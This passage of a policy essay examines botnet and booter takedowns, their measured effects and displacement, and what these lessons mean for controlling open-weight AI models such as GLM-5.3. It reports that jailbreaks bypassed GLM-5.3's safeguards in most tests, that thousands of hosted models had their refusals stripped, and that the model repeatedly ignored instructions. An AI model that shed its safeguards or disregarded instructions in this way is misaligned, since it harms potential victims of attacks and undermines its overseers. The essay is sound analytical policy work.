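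For the image maker and the intruder, the phone rules are useful mainly as a model. The nearest equivalent for an intruder is a duty on cloud firms to know their customers. The record of the phone rules suggests how such duties should be designed. The power to disconnect a company has achieved more than fines have. A list of approved companies is useful only if a removed company can't return the next week, and companies that earn money from bad customers can't be relied on to judge them. The duties may also take years to work, since large carriers had to start signing calls by June 2021 and barely half of calls arrived with a signature five years later.

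Fraudsters can get around these rules by using messaging apps. Signing covers voice calls on the phone network but not text messages, and the FCC's requirement that carriers block texts from suspect numbers doesn't extend to apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage. Someone can use a cloned voice to record a plea for money and send it as a voice message through an app, and no phone carrier will have a call to sign or trace.

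## Botnets and attack-for-hire sites: how long do takedowns last?

Phone carriers are mostly lawful businesses that a regulator can warn or disconnect, but many online offenders rely on services run by other criminals, which police can only stop by breaking them up. Police have repeatedly tried this against botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and booters (websites that sell attacks that flood a victim's internet connection). Researchers have measured the results unusually well, so these cases are some of the best evidence on displacement. They also matter for open-weight models because someone who runs a model at home can sell access to it through a website much like a booter.

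### How a botnet works

To build a botnet, an operator infects other people's machines, such as office computers, home routers or web cameras, with malicious software (malware). The owners rarely notice. Each infected machine regularly contacts a command server for instructions, which might be to send spam, flood a website with traffic or install more malware.

The malware usually finds its command server through a domain name, so the operator can replace a lost server by pointing the same name at a new one. Some operators also prepare to lose the domain name. The Necurs malware could generate millions of domain names, any of which its operators might register next, according to Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines and warns their owners.

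Operators often make money by selling access to infected computers. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes malware that had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Its operators sold access to some of them to ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment. The gangs attacked at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million. The people who write the malware, run the network and extort the victims may therefore not know one another.

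### Takedown tools and their legal basis

Investigators in the United States can get a warrant to seize a server by showing a judge probable cause to believe that it holds evidence of a crime or that someone used it to commit one. If the server is abroad, they need help from the police there.

They can also seize the domain names. Federal forfeiture law lets the government take property used in computer crimes, and prosecutors treat domain names as property. The warrant goes to the company that sold the name or the one that keeps the master list for endings such as .com, so seizure works best when those companies are American.

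Once investigators control the domain, they can redirect its traffic to their own server, known as a sinkhole. Infected machines then connect to that server, so investigators can count them and warn their owners. The domain warrant often covers this step, but the Justice Department has also used civil law. To take over the Coreflood botnet in 2011 and Gameover Zeus in 2014, it sued the operators and obtained injunctions under laws against fraud and illegal wiretapping.

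Removing malware from victims' machines is more intrusive, because the government changes computers whose owners have done nothing wrong and may not know it is happening. Investigators usually rely on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Since December 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more federal court districts. Before that, investigators faced having to ask a judge in each district. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners.

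Arrests usually rest on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In the US Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, prosecutors alleged that a 22-year-old from Eugene ran a botnet that attacked victims in more than 80 countries. If the suspect lives abroad, prosecutors need extradition.

Private companies can also start takedowns, an approach Microsoft pioneered, according to Dark Reading's *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary*. Microsoft files a John Doe suit, usually under hacking and trademark law, and asks the court for an order transferring the operators' domains.

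### Emotet, Qakbot and the tools that came back

In January 2021 police from several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet of about 1.6 million machines that often delivered other gangs' malware. It had accounted for 7% of attacks on organisations worldwide. Ten months later Emotet was sending Spanish-language messages from two new networks with different encryption. The people behind TrickBot, another large botnet, began rebuilding within a few weeks of a takedown in 2020. Necurs, by contrast, largely disappeared after Microsoft and the security company Bitsight acted against it in March 2020.

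Emotet did eventually fade. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future saw it vanish and return several times before its activity stopped in May 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Takedowns Show Progress, But Fight Against Cybercrime Not Over*. It reappeared briefly a few weeks later and was quiet again when they published their findings in January 2024. They thought the takedown had probably contributed by making the operators' work harder. But in July 2022 Microsoft had also disabled macros, small programs inside documents that Emotet used to get into computers, so it is hard to credit the police operation with an end that came more than two years later.

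Authorities took down the Qakbot botnet on 29 August 2023. The FBI redirected its traffic to servers the agency controlled, then used them to delete the malware from victims' computers under a court order. The authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency and a database of more than 700,000 infections in 230 countries. Shadowserver used the database to alert defenders. According to Recorded Future, Qakbot later made only a limited comeback, and criminals had to use older versions or write new ones.

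Recorded Future's third case, Cobalt Strike, is the closest to an open-weight model. Security testers use this commercial program to imitate intruders, and criminals use cracked copies of it. In March 2023 its owner, Fortra, tried with Microsoft and a health-industry group to shut down the servers behind those copies. Criminal use dropped sharply but was back at its old level a month later. The criminals still had the software, so they only had to set up new servers.

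### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have moved from single takedowns to a continuing campaign called Operation Endgame, which focuses on the malware that gives other criminals their first access to a victim. Europol announced the first round, against droppers (malware used mainly to install other malware), in *Largest ever operation against botnets hits dropper malware ecosystem* (2024). The figures below come from Riehle (2024), *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*; Riehle (2025), *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*; INCIBE, *Ransomware infrastructure dismantled in new phase of Operation Endgame*; Shadowserver; and Otto (2026), *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*.

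| Round | Main targets | What police reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee | Four arrests and over 100 servers |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, TrickBot, WarmCookie | 300 servers, 650 domains, 20 international arrest warrants, and €3.5 million in cryptocurrency |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys | Databases covering more than 525,000 infections |
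| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | Logins for about 1.4 million websites and almost 30 million other stolen credentials |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 servers and 257 domains |

Police have targeted several malware families more than once. Bumblebee was a target in both 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 list also includes Qakbot and TrickBot, which earlier operations had already targeted. StealC lost servers in June 2026, and police dismantled another 102 five months later. The 102 may have been replacements or servers that police hadn't reached the first time, but in either case StealC had survived. Latrodectus was active again within months of the May 2025 operation.

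The campaign still does some good when the malware returns, because victims can learn from the seized databases that their passwords have leaked. Police and their partners gave the latest data to public services where people can check whether their passwords were stolen. Changing a stolen password makes a victim safer even if the thief buys a new server the same day.

### The March 2026 action

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted together against the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports more than three million infected devices. Most were equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and home routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, who ordered attacks on victims around the world. Court documents attribute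 more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to KimWolf and 1,000 to Mossad. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record at the time.

American investigators used seizure warrants against domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure, while the Canadian and German police targeted the people who ran the networks. The Justice Department thanked about twenty companies for their help, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Google and PayPal. Akamai, which was also thanked and protects websites from such attacks, wrote that the operation also shut down related attack-for-hire services.

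Security specialists quoted in SC Media's *US, Canada and Germany take down four large DDoS botnets* expected the takedown's effect to be temporary. The operators lost control of the infected cameras and routers, but these still had the same flaws. Most owners will never install an update, so another criminal can infect the devices again. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig added that AI has made it easier to rebuild a network at scale.

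Intruders also route their traffic through botnets of home devices to hide their own addresses, so each repaired device leaves them one fewer to use.

### The booter takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Counts of seized servers don't show how much crime the seizures stopped. The best evidence on the effect of takedowns comes from booters, which are attack-for-hire sites. They cost a few dollars a month, and the typical customer is a young person who wants to knock an opponent out of an online game. Operators say the sites are for testing one's own servers, but most use is illegal.

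Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied what they call the most extensive booter takedown up to then. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On 5 May 2023 they seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. The researchers, most of them at British universities, had helped police by monitoring and ranking the booters beforehand. Their mostly disappointing findings are more credible because they had a reason to hope the takedown had worked.

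The researchers had four counts of attacks from July 2021 to June 2023, with more than 47 million records in total. Two came from Hopscotch and AmpPot, which are networks of decoy computers. In a common type of booter attack, the attacker sends a small request to a badly configured machine and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the machine sends a much larger reply to the victim. The decoys pose as such machines and record who the victim is. The third count came from the company Netscout, based on alerts from its customers' networks. For the fourth, the researchers visited 207 booters every Monday and noted the running attack totals that many of them advertise.

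Attacks rise and fall with school holidays, so simply comparing the numbers before and after a takedown would be misleading. The researchers modelled how many attacks to expect each week, given the trend and the time of year, and then estimated how much each takedown changed that number. The estimates are on a natural log scale. For December 2022, the estimate in the Hopscotch data is −0.50. Since e^−0.50 is 0.61, attacks ran at 61% of the expected level, a fall of 39%. The table converts the other estimates in the same way.

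| Count | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Estimated effect, December 2022 | Estimated effect, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | +27%, not significant |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −33%, not significant |
| Netscout, attack types booters favour | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | +3%, not significant |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | 0%, not significant |

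Vu and colleagues summarise the December effect as a 20 to 40% fall in attacks worldwide. All four counts show a statistically significant drop, which is good evidence that attacks did fall. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and in the Hopscotch data they later exceeded their earlier level.

The May seizures had no clear effect in any of the counts. The two decoy networks record the same kind of attack, but one showed a rise and the other a fall, which suggests that they are too noisy to detect a modest change. In the two steadier counts, the estimated effect was close to zero.

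Even the December figure may be too high. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and the same model gives a 37% drop in the Hopscotch data at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The Netscout data show an 18% drop that Christmas, slightly more than the 16% for the takedown. The other two counts show no significant fall in 2021, so the seizures probably had some effect, but the researchers call the measured drop an upper bound.

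If a takedown cuts attacks by 30% for six weeks, it prevents roughly 1.8 weeks' worth of attacks (0.30 × 6), or about 3.5% of a year's total. That may justify seizing a few dozen domains, especially during the school holidays, but after a single operation most of the year's attacks would still happen.

### Where the customers went

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most used a nearly identical name with a different ending, such as .net in place of .com. All 11 booters seized in May returned, after a median of 42 hours. The nine that police had seized twice were back online a median of one hour after buying a new domain, so their operators had evidently learned to prepare. Operators were also moving away from American companies, which had sold 88% of the domains seized in December but 69% of those seized in May.

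The returning sites, though, attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had. Two of the operators who gave up tried to sell their source code or domains or looked for freelance work.

Attacks still recovered, so customers or attackers found other routes. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves and stayed about the same size. The growth came from small new services. Some users may also have switched to attacks that the decoys don't record. Displacement was therefore strong across the market, even though many individual businesses never got their customers back.

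An earlier set of seizures, in December 2018, suggests one reason for this. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a seized booter whose operator had registered a replacement domain in advance. Within three days, that domain was among the world's million most popular sites. The seizures had closed the websites where customers placed orders, but the badly configured machines that carried out the attacks were probably still online.

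### What the earlier Cambridge study found about warnings and arrests

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, published in 2019, had already compared several kinds of police action. They used five years of data from decoys and the totals that booters reported from late 2017. Their model looked for periods between June 2016 and April 2019 when attacks fell well below the expected level, and they then checked what had happened at the time:

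- After the closure of the booter section of HackForums, a large hacking forum, in October 2016, attacks were 30% lower for 13 weeks.
- After the FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests in December 2018, they were 32% lower for 10 weeks.
- After police seized Webstresser, then the biggest booter, and arrested its alleged administrators in April 2018, they were 21% lower for three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, probably in revenge.

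Looking for the cause of a drop in attacks after the fact can lead to crediting police for a coincidence, and the researchers are careful about this. Differences between countries give some support for a police effect. For instance, Webstresser's closure had a clear effect in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia.

Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell after people linked to the vDOS booter and the Mirai botnet were sentenced, but the size of the fall varied widely between countries, and other police actions were under way at the time of the second sentencing. This fits Nagin's finding that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. A teenager who reads a short news story about somebody else's sentence learns little about their own chances of being caught.

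Warnings worked better. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising all year, levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

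This is stronger evidence than a drop after a seizure, because the United States serves as a comparison. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked on newcomers, many of whom believed that using a booter was more or less legal. But the effect faded after the campaign stopped, and similar advertisements in other European countries had mixed results.

### Why some takedowns last longer

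Arrests can matter because an operator who remains free can rebuild. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, expects a lasting decline in the use of the tool VenomRAT after the arrest of its alleged developer. Latrodectus, by contrast, resurfaced after police seized its servers. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, concludes from this case that takedowns without arrests merely produce "smarter criminals". But when police arrested Webstresser's alleged administrators in four countries, attacks recovered within weeks because customers could go elsewhere. Arrests are probably most useful against a tool that is hard to replace.

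Seized records also let police pursue customers. The operator of the SmokeLoader botnet, who used the name Superstar, charged other criminals to install malware on infected machines. Customers bought access to record keystrokes, watch people through webcams or lock their files. Police seized the customer database in the first round of Operation Endgame, and ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes what followed. Investigators matched usernames to real people, searched homes and questioned suspects, several of whom let police examine their devices. Some had resold the service at a markup. In April 2025 Europol announced five detentions.

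For enforcement against anonymous users, the most valuable result of a takedown may be the supplier's customer records. As with Welcome to Video, these records led police to customers who had seemed anonymous. They won't name everyone, and police may still need to trace payments.

Police have applied this to booters too. After seizing 27 of them in December 2024, they identified 300 users for further action. In April 2026 they seized another 53 domains, and European police emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop, according to news reports listed by the security company Aviatrix. If the British advertisements are a guide, the emails could be more effective than the seizures, because they reach people who thought they were anonymous.

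Police can also damage the trust that an illegal market depends on. Before the December 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. Few people saw these sites directly, since they drew about 7,000 visits in two months and little activity after that. But the agency later revealed them, and forum members began warning one another that a new booter might be a trap. In the forum discussions that Vu and colleagues read, people had become more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier, and few still claimed that booters were legal. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the study, recommends repeated waves of takedowns to keep the market unstable. The weak result of the May 2023 wave is a reason for caution, since the operators who had stayed on after December were the most committed.

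Police have also begun to target so-called bulletproof hosts, companies that rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. In late 2025 the authorities took down a major one in the Netherlands, CrazyRDP. Over the same half-year Spamhaus counted 76% fewer live botnet command servers on Huawei's network, 43% fewer on Amazon's and 41% fewer on Google's, which Arnold takes as a sign that these companies were handling complaints better. But the numbers rose significantly at three other hosting companies, and Arnold expects "threat movements, rather than a lasting decline". This is displacement again, though it may help defenders, because a few disreputable networks are easier to block than Amazon.

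### What carries over to open-weight models

A downloaded model has no command server or domain name, so there is nothing to redirect. Rule 41 doesn't help either, because it lets the government clean up hacked computers, and the person running a model locally put it there on purpose. Police could seize that person's computer with an ordinary warrant, but they would have to find the person first.

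The Cobalt Strike takedown suggests that recalling a misused model would not stop the misuse. Criminals kept their copies of the software, and a month after the takedown they were as active as before. The companies could at least attack the servers that Cobalt Strike needs to control the machines it has broken into, but a model that writes scam scripts or makes sexual images needs no such server.

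Police can use every tool they have used on booters against businesses built on open-weight models. A website that turns uploaded photographs into sexual images has a domain, rented machines, customer accounts and a way to take payment, as the Danish site in Operation Cumberland did. Its customer list might identify people whom the model's developer could never have found. Booter customers rarely tried to hide. Only about 2% of visits to seized booters came through a proxy, a service that conceals the visitor's address, and none came through Tor. If people who pay for fake nude pictures of classmates are equally careless, a seized database would expose many of them, and a warning shown when they search for such a site might deter some of the rest. This is a guess, because nobody has measured it for image sites as Collier and colleagues did for booters, but it would be inexpensive to test.

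Such sites would probably reappear at least as quickly as booters did, because their operators need only a copy of the weights, a rented machine and a new domain. Police would therefore probably gain more from seizing the customer records than from seizing the domain.

When an image site closes, its customers could also download a similar model and run it at home, where nobody keeps a customer list. Booter customers have to find another site, because running these attacks alone takes skill and suitable servers. Many image-site customers won't bother running a model themselves, since it takes some technical effort and a decent graphics card, and Vu and colleagues argue that reducing a mass market to a few skilled individuals would itself be a success. But as the software gets easier to use, closing the sites will push more customers to generate images at home, where they are harder to trace.

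Takedowns of ordinary criminal infrastructure still affect intruders who run a model locally. The model may find the flaw, but the intruder needs servers, and often a botnet, to exploit it and hide where the attack comes from. Police can seize these without knowing that a model was involved.

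## Model hosts and rented computers: limits on getting and running the weights

After police close a website that makes sexual images, its operator can open another with a copy of the weights, a rented machine and a new domain. Preventing this would require control over the copies or the machines, which could come from the developer that publishes the weights, the site that hosts them, or the firm that rents out the computer. Kraakman's third condition, that gatekeepers prevent the misconduct reliably, is hard for all three to meet.

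### Attempts to recall weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the first version of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for the weights. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another rather than from a central site. Meta sent removal notices to GitHub and Hugging Face under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets copyright owners demand that a website take down a copy. GitHub removed a script that fetched the files, but the torrent had no central host to notify because scattered volunteers were sharing it. Within weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

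The notices also rested on a weak copyright claim. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright may not cover weights, a host that refused to comply might well have won in court. After Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download in July 2023, it had little reason to pursue copies of the older model.

The second case concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the American company Runway published on Hugging Face in October 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the public collection of image links used to train the model, included links to about 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing models built on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face page, including the model, without explanation. Other users reposted a copy on the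 site under an account that describes itself as a mirror of the old page. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's address stopped working until somebody changed the address.

Neither recall was very determined. Runway doesn't seem to have asked anyone else to delete the model, and Hugging Face could have removed the mirror. A government that pressed every large host at once would do better, at least at keeping newcomers from finding a model by searching. But it would have no more success against torrents than Meta did, and an offender needs to find only one surviving copy.

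### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained this ability by having the model practise cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.

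GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning a flaw into a working attack. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 54.4% on the ExploitBench test, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In a six-hour trial on a similar test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored what the model did. Screening and monitoring both need a server controlled by someone other than the user, so only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Z.ai justified publishing the weights anyway by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers deserve strong defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them.

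That is a serious argument, and Z.ai had some evidence for it. Alongside the announcement, it published a ledger of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. But that is an average of about nine flaws per project, and many such projects depend on volunteers who would struggle to fix nine flaws in two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts the delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Those companies can require registration for as long as they choose, but Z.ai could restrict access only until the weights were available to download.

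Z.ai planned to make the model available for download at the end of August, and Lambert's lecture slides, *Open Language Models* (2026), list it under that month. Outsiders then began to test it.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an assessment on 17 September that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. It concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but also helps defenders.

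Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so the comparison favors its own product. The exact percentage matters little for local use. CAISI had already tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it potentially harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST (2026) added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

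The findings about ability are better supported, because several groups without Anthropic's commercial interest reached similar results. The security research firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

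In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 wrote a working exploit for already public browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Someone running the model locally can keep trying, so the rate per attempt understates the danger. If attempts were independent, ten tries would succeed at least once 72% of the time (1 − 0.88^10). The model probably fails repeatedly on the same difficult flaws, so the true figure is lower. Public flaws mostly threaten people who haven't installed the latest update.

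### Has anyone used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack?

Nathan Lambert had been sceptical of the alarm over Mythos in April. In an October post, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made people fear Mythos, but that more than a month after its release there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, incidents would have increased, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

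This view became harder to defend in the following weeks, when a run of critical flaws came to light in widely used software, including GitLab, and people began to call the month Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the earlier post but admitted to being "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of repairs. One of Lambert's examples shows that an attacker needs more than a flaw. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

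The lack of known attacks using GLM-5.3 offers little reassurance. Nobody holds logs for people who run the model themselves, and investigators who examine a break-in usually can't see which program was used to plan it. The public record would therefore look much the same whether criminals had used the model ten times or ten thousand times.

If open-weight models had crippled hospitals or power grids, people would have noticed even if they couldn't name the model. So Lambert's evidence counts against the forecasts of immediate disaster, but much less against the claim that ordinary criminals are quietly getting better tools. Two months is also a short time to test either prediction.

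### What the June directive could do

The American government can act quickly when a developer holds the only copies of a model. The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 took Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline worldwide within hours. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 for users everywhere and published a list of the hacking uses its filters are meant to block.

The order therefore worked immediately, and Anthropic could reverse its effects once the dispute was over. A similar order about GLM-5.3 would not work immediately, and Z.ai could not reverse its effects, because Z.ai is in China and no longer controls the copies. American law reaches Hugging Face, but ModelScope, a model library that Alibaba runs, is not in the same position, and people who already had the file would keep it.

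Foreign customers who lost Claude in June also soon had a replacement in GLM-5.2. *Model Panic*, an article from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, dates the model's release to 13 June, the day after the directive, while CAISI dates it to 16 June. The article complains more broadly that American nervousness about open models gives ground to China. The June episode supports that complaint in one respect, since the directive restricted American models in the same week that a Chinese developer released a rival for free.

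The head start from restricting a model is also getting shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months later. The Stimson Center's article had predicted an open equivalent of Mythos within about a year. Anthropic compares GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks with that of the original Mythos, though GLM-5.3 still trails the newer Mythos 5.

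### What Hugging Face removes

Most people get weights from Hugging Face rather than through torrents. A search there returns the model, its documentation and many derivative models. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published on 11 November by the newsletter Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) examined how the company applies that policy.

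In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards stripped out, which the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. It left up other models by the same uploader, including another altered GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. It also left up models by other people that were openly marketed for attacks. One uploader claimed to have tested a model by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

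In July, more than 6,500 models on the site carried tags showing that somebody had removed their safeguards. The policy concerns what a model is designed for, so it doesn't clearly cover them. A person may remove refusals so that a model will explain to a student how a virus works, or write a violent novel. The developer of one tool for doing this told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into an "answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought it unhelpful to offer the altered models to everyone. He called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

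Hugging Face could review all 6,500 of these models. At half an hour each, that would take 3,250 hours, less than two years' work for one person. Some uploaders state their purpose in the model's name, so the worst cases take almost no effort to detect. Kraakman's model of the bouncer, who turns people away on simple grounds, fits this job well.

But if a host removes only models advertised for crime, or searches for the tags, people will upload the same files under less obvious labels. A host could test how each model responds to harmful requests, but it would then have to decide how much refusing is enough, and many harmless research models refuse nothing because nobody trained them to. Removal would still help against less skilled offenders, who, like the host, rely on clear labels.

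Limits on hosting matter most for sexual images. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate particular real people, overwhelmingly women. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times. Most were on Civitai, a site devoted to image models. In June 2026 Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude pictures of senior American politicians. A host can judge models like these far more easily than an altered language model, because a real woman's name in the title of a sexual image model leaves little doubt about its purpose. But an offender who wants to imitate a classmate won't find a ready-made model of her and will have to use a general one.

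Hugging Face's incentives may soon change because Nvidia has announced that it is buying the company. Nvidia is easier to pressure than a small host because it is a large American business with a great deal to lose from a court case or a hostile regulator. But it also sells the chips on which people run these models, so popular downloads help its main business. Kraakman's second condition, that gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent misconduct, seems more likely to describe Hugging Face after the sale than before it.

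### Safeguards that survive alteration

Hosts would have less to police if altering a model did not remove its safeguards. Researchers have tried two broad approaches, with different results.

The first is to train the finished model so that its safeguards resist further training. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method withstood thousands of steps of hostile training. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack often defeated this defence and another like it. A safeguard that passes its inventors' tests may therefore fail against a different attack. Such a safeguard is a poor basis for releasing a dangerous model, because attackers may try for years and the developer can't fix copies already released.

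The second approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that later alterations can't restore it. In 2025 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of that material, far more than models protected only after training could resist, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This is the most encouraging result in the field so far, though the models were small and an opponent with more data and money could presumably teach them the missing knowledge.

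Filtering suits narrow subjects that most users never need. It works less well for the three offenders here. A voice model needs to imitate voices, so a developer can't filter out the skill that a fraudster wants. A coding model that understands software well enough to repair it will also understand how it fails. GLM-5.3 would probably have been less dangerous if Z.ai had left out the cyber practice. But if Lambert is right that most of Mythos's hacking skill came from ordinary training on code, much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability would have developed anyway.

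Image models are the most hopeful of the three cases, since a generator doesn't need to train on sexual images to be useful. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users complained, and the company loosened the filter in the next version. Filtering training data can protect only future models, so it had no effect on version 1.5, which a large part of the community kept using.

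### Renting the computer

An intruder who wants to run a model as large as GLM-5.3 will usually need someone else's computer. The kind of service they use determines what the supplier learns.

| Where the model runs | Who may hold a record | What the record can show |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells access to open-weight models | The seller | Account, payment, network address, and the prompts if the seller keeps them |
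| A machine rented from a cloud firm | The cloud firm | Account, payment, type of machine, hours of use and volume of traffic |
| Somebody else's unprotected server | The server's owner, if it keeps logs | The network address of whoever connected |
| The offender's own computer | Nobody | Nothing |

Sellers of access can screen requests and close accounts like any hosted provider, though some attract customers by promising not to store prompts. They also offer the same models and compete on price, so a seller that refuses too many requests will lose customers to one that refuses fewer. Kraakman saw the same weakness in auditors, because a dishonest client needs to find only one who is willing.

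A cloud firm that rents out a bare machine knows much less, because it doesn't normally look at what customers run. Businesses would not put confidential data on its machines if it did. The firm can't identify an intruder from the size of the order either, since a start-up testing a chatbot might place the same one. A full-precision copy of GLM-5.3 needs sixteen high-end chips. At about $100 a day per chip, the price implied by Lambert's April estimate for Mythos, they would cost $1,600 a day, or $4,800 for a three-day job.

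The United States came close to requiring identity checks on some of these customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms and their foreign resellers collect and verify every foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses. The proposal would also have made firms report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

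The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the AI reporting duty. The identity checks kept their legal basis, an order Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, but the department did not finalize them in 2025 either.

The rule would have had large gaps even if it had taken effect. It covered only foreign customers, so Americans could have rented machines as before, and foreigners would have had a motive to pose as Americans. Its reporting duty applied to training models, not to using finished ones. Identity checks also fail when someone uses a stolen account. The group that Microsoft sued in December 2024 had used stolen credentials, so checking those accounts would have identified the companies the credentials were stolen from.

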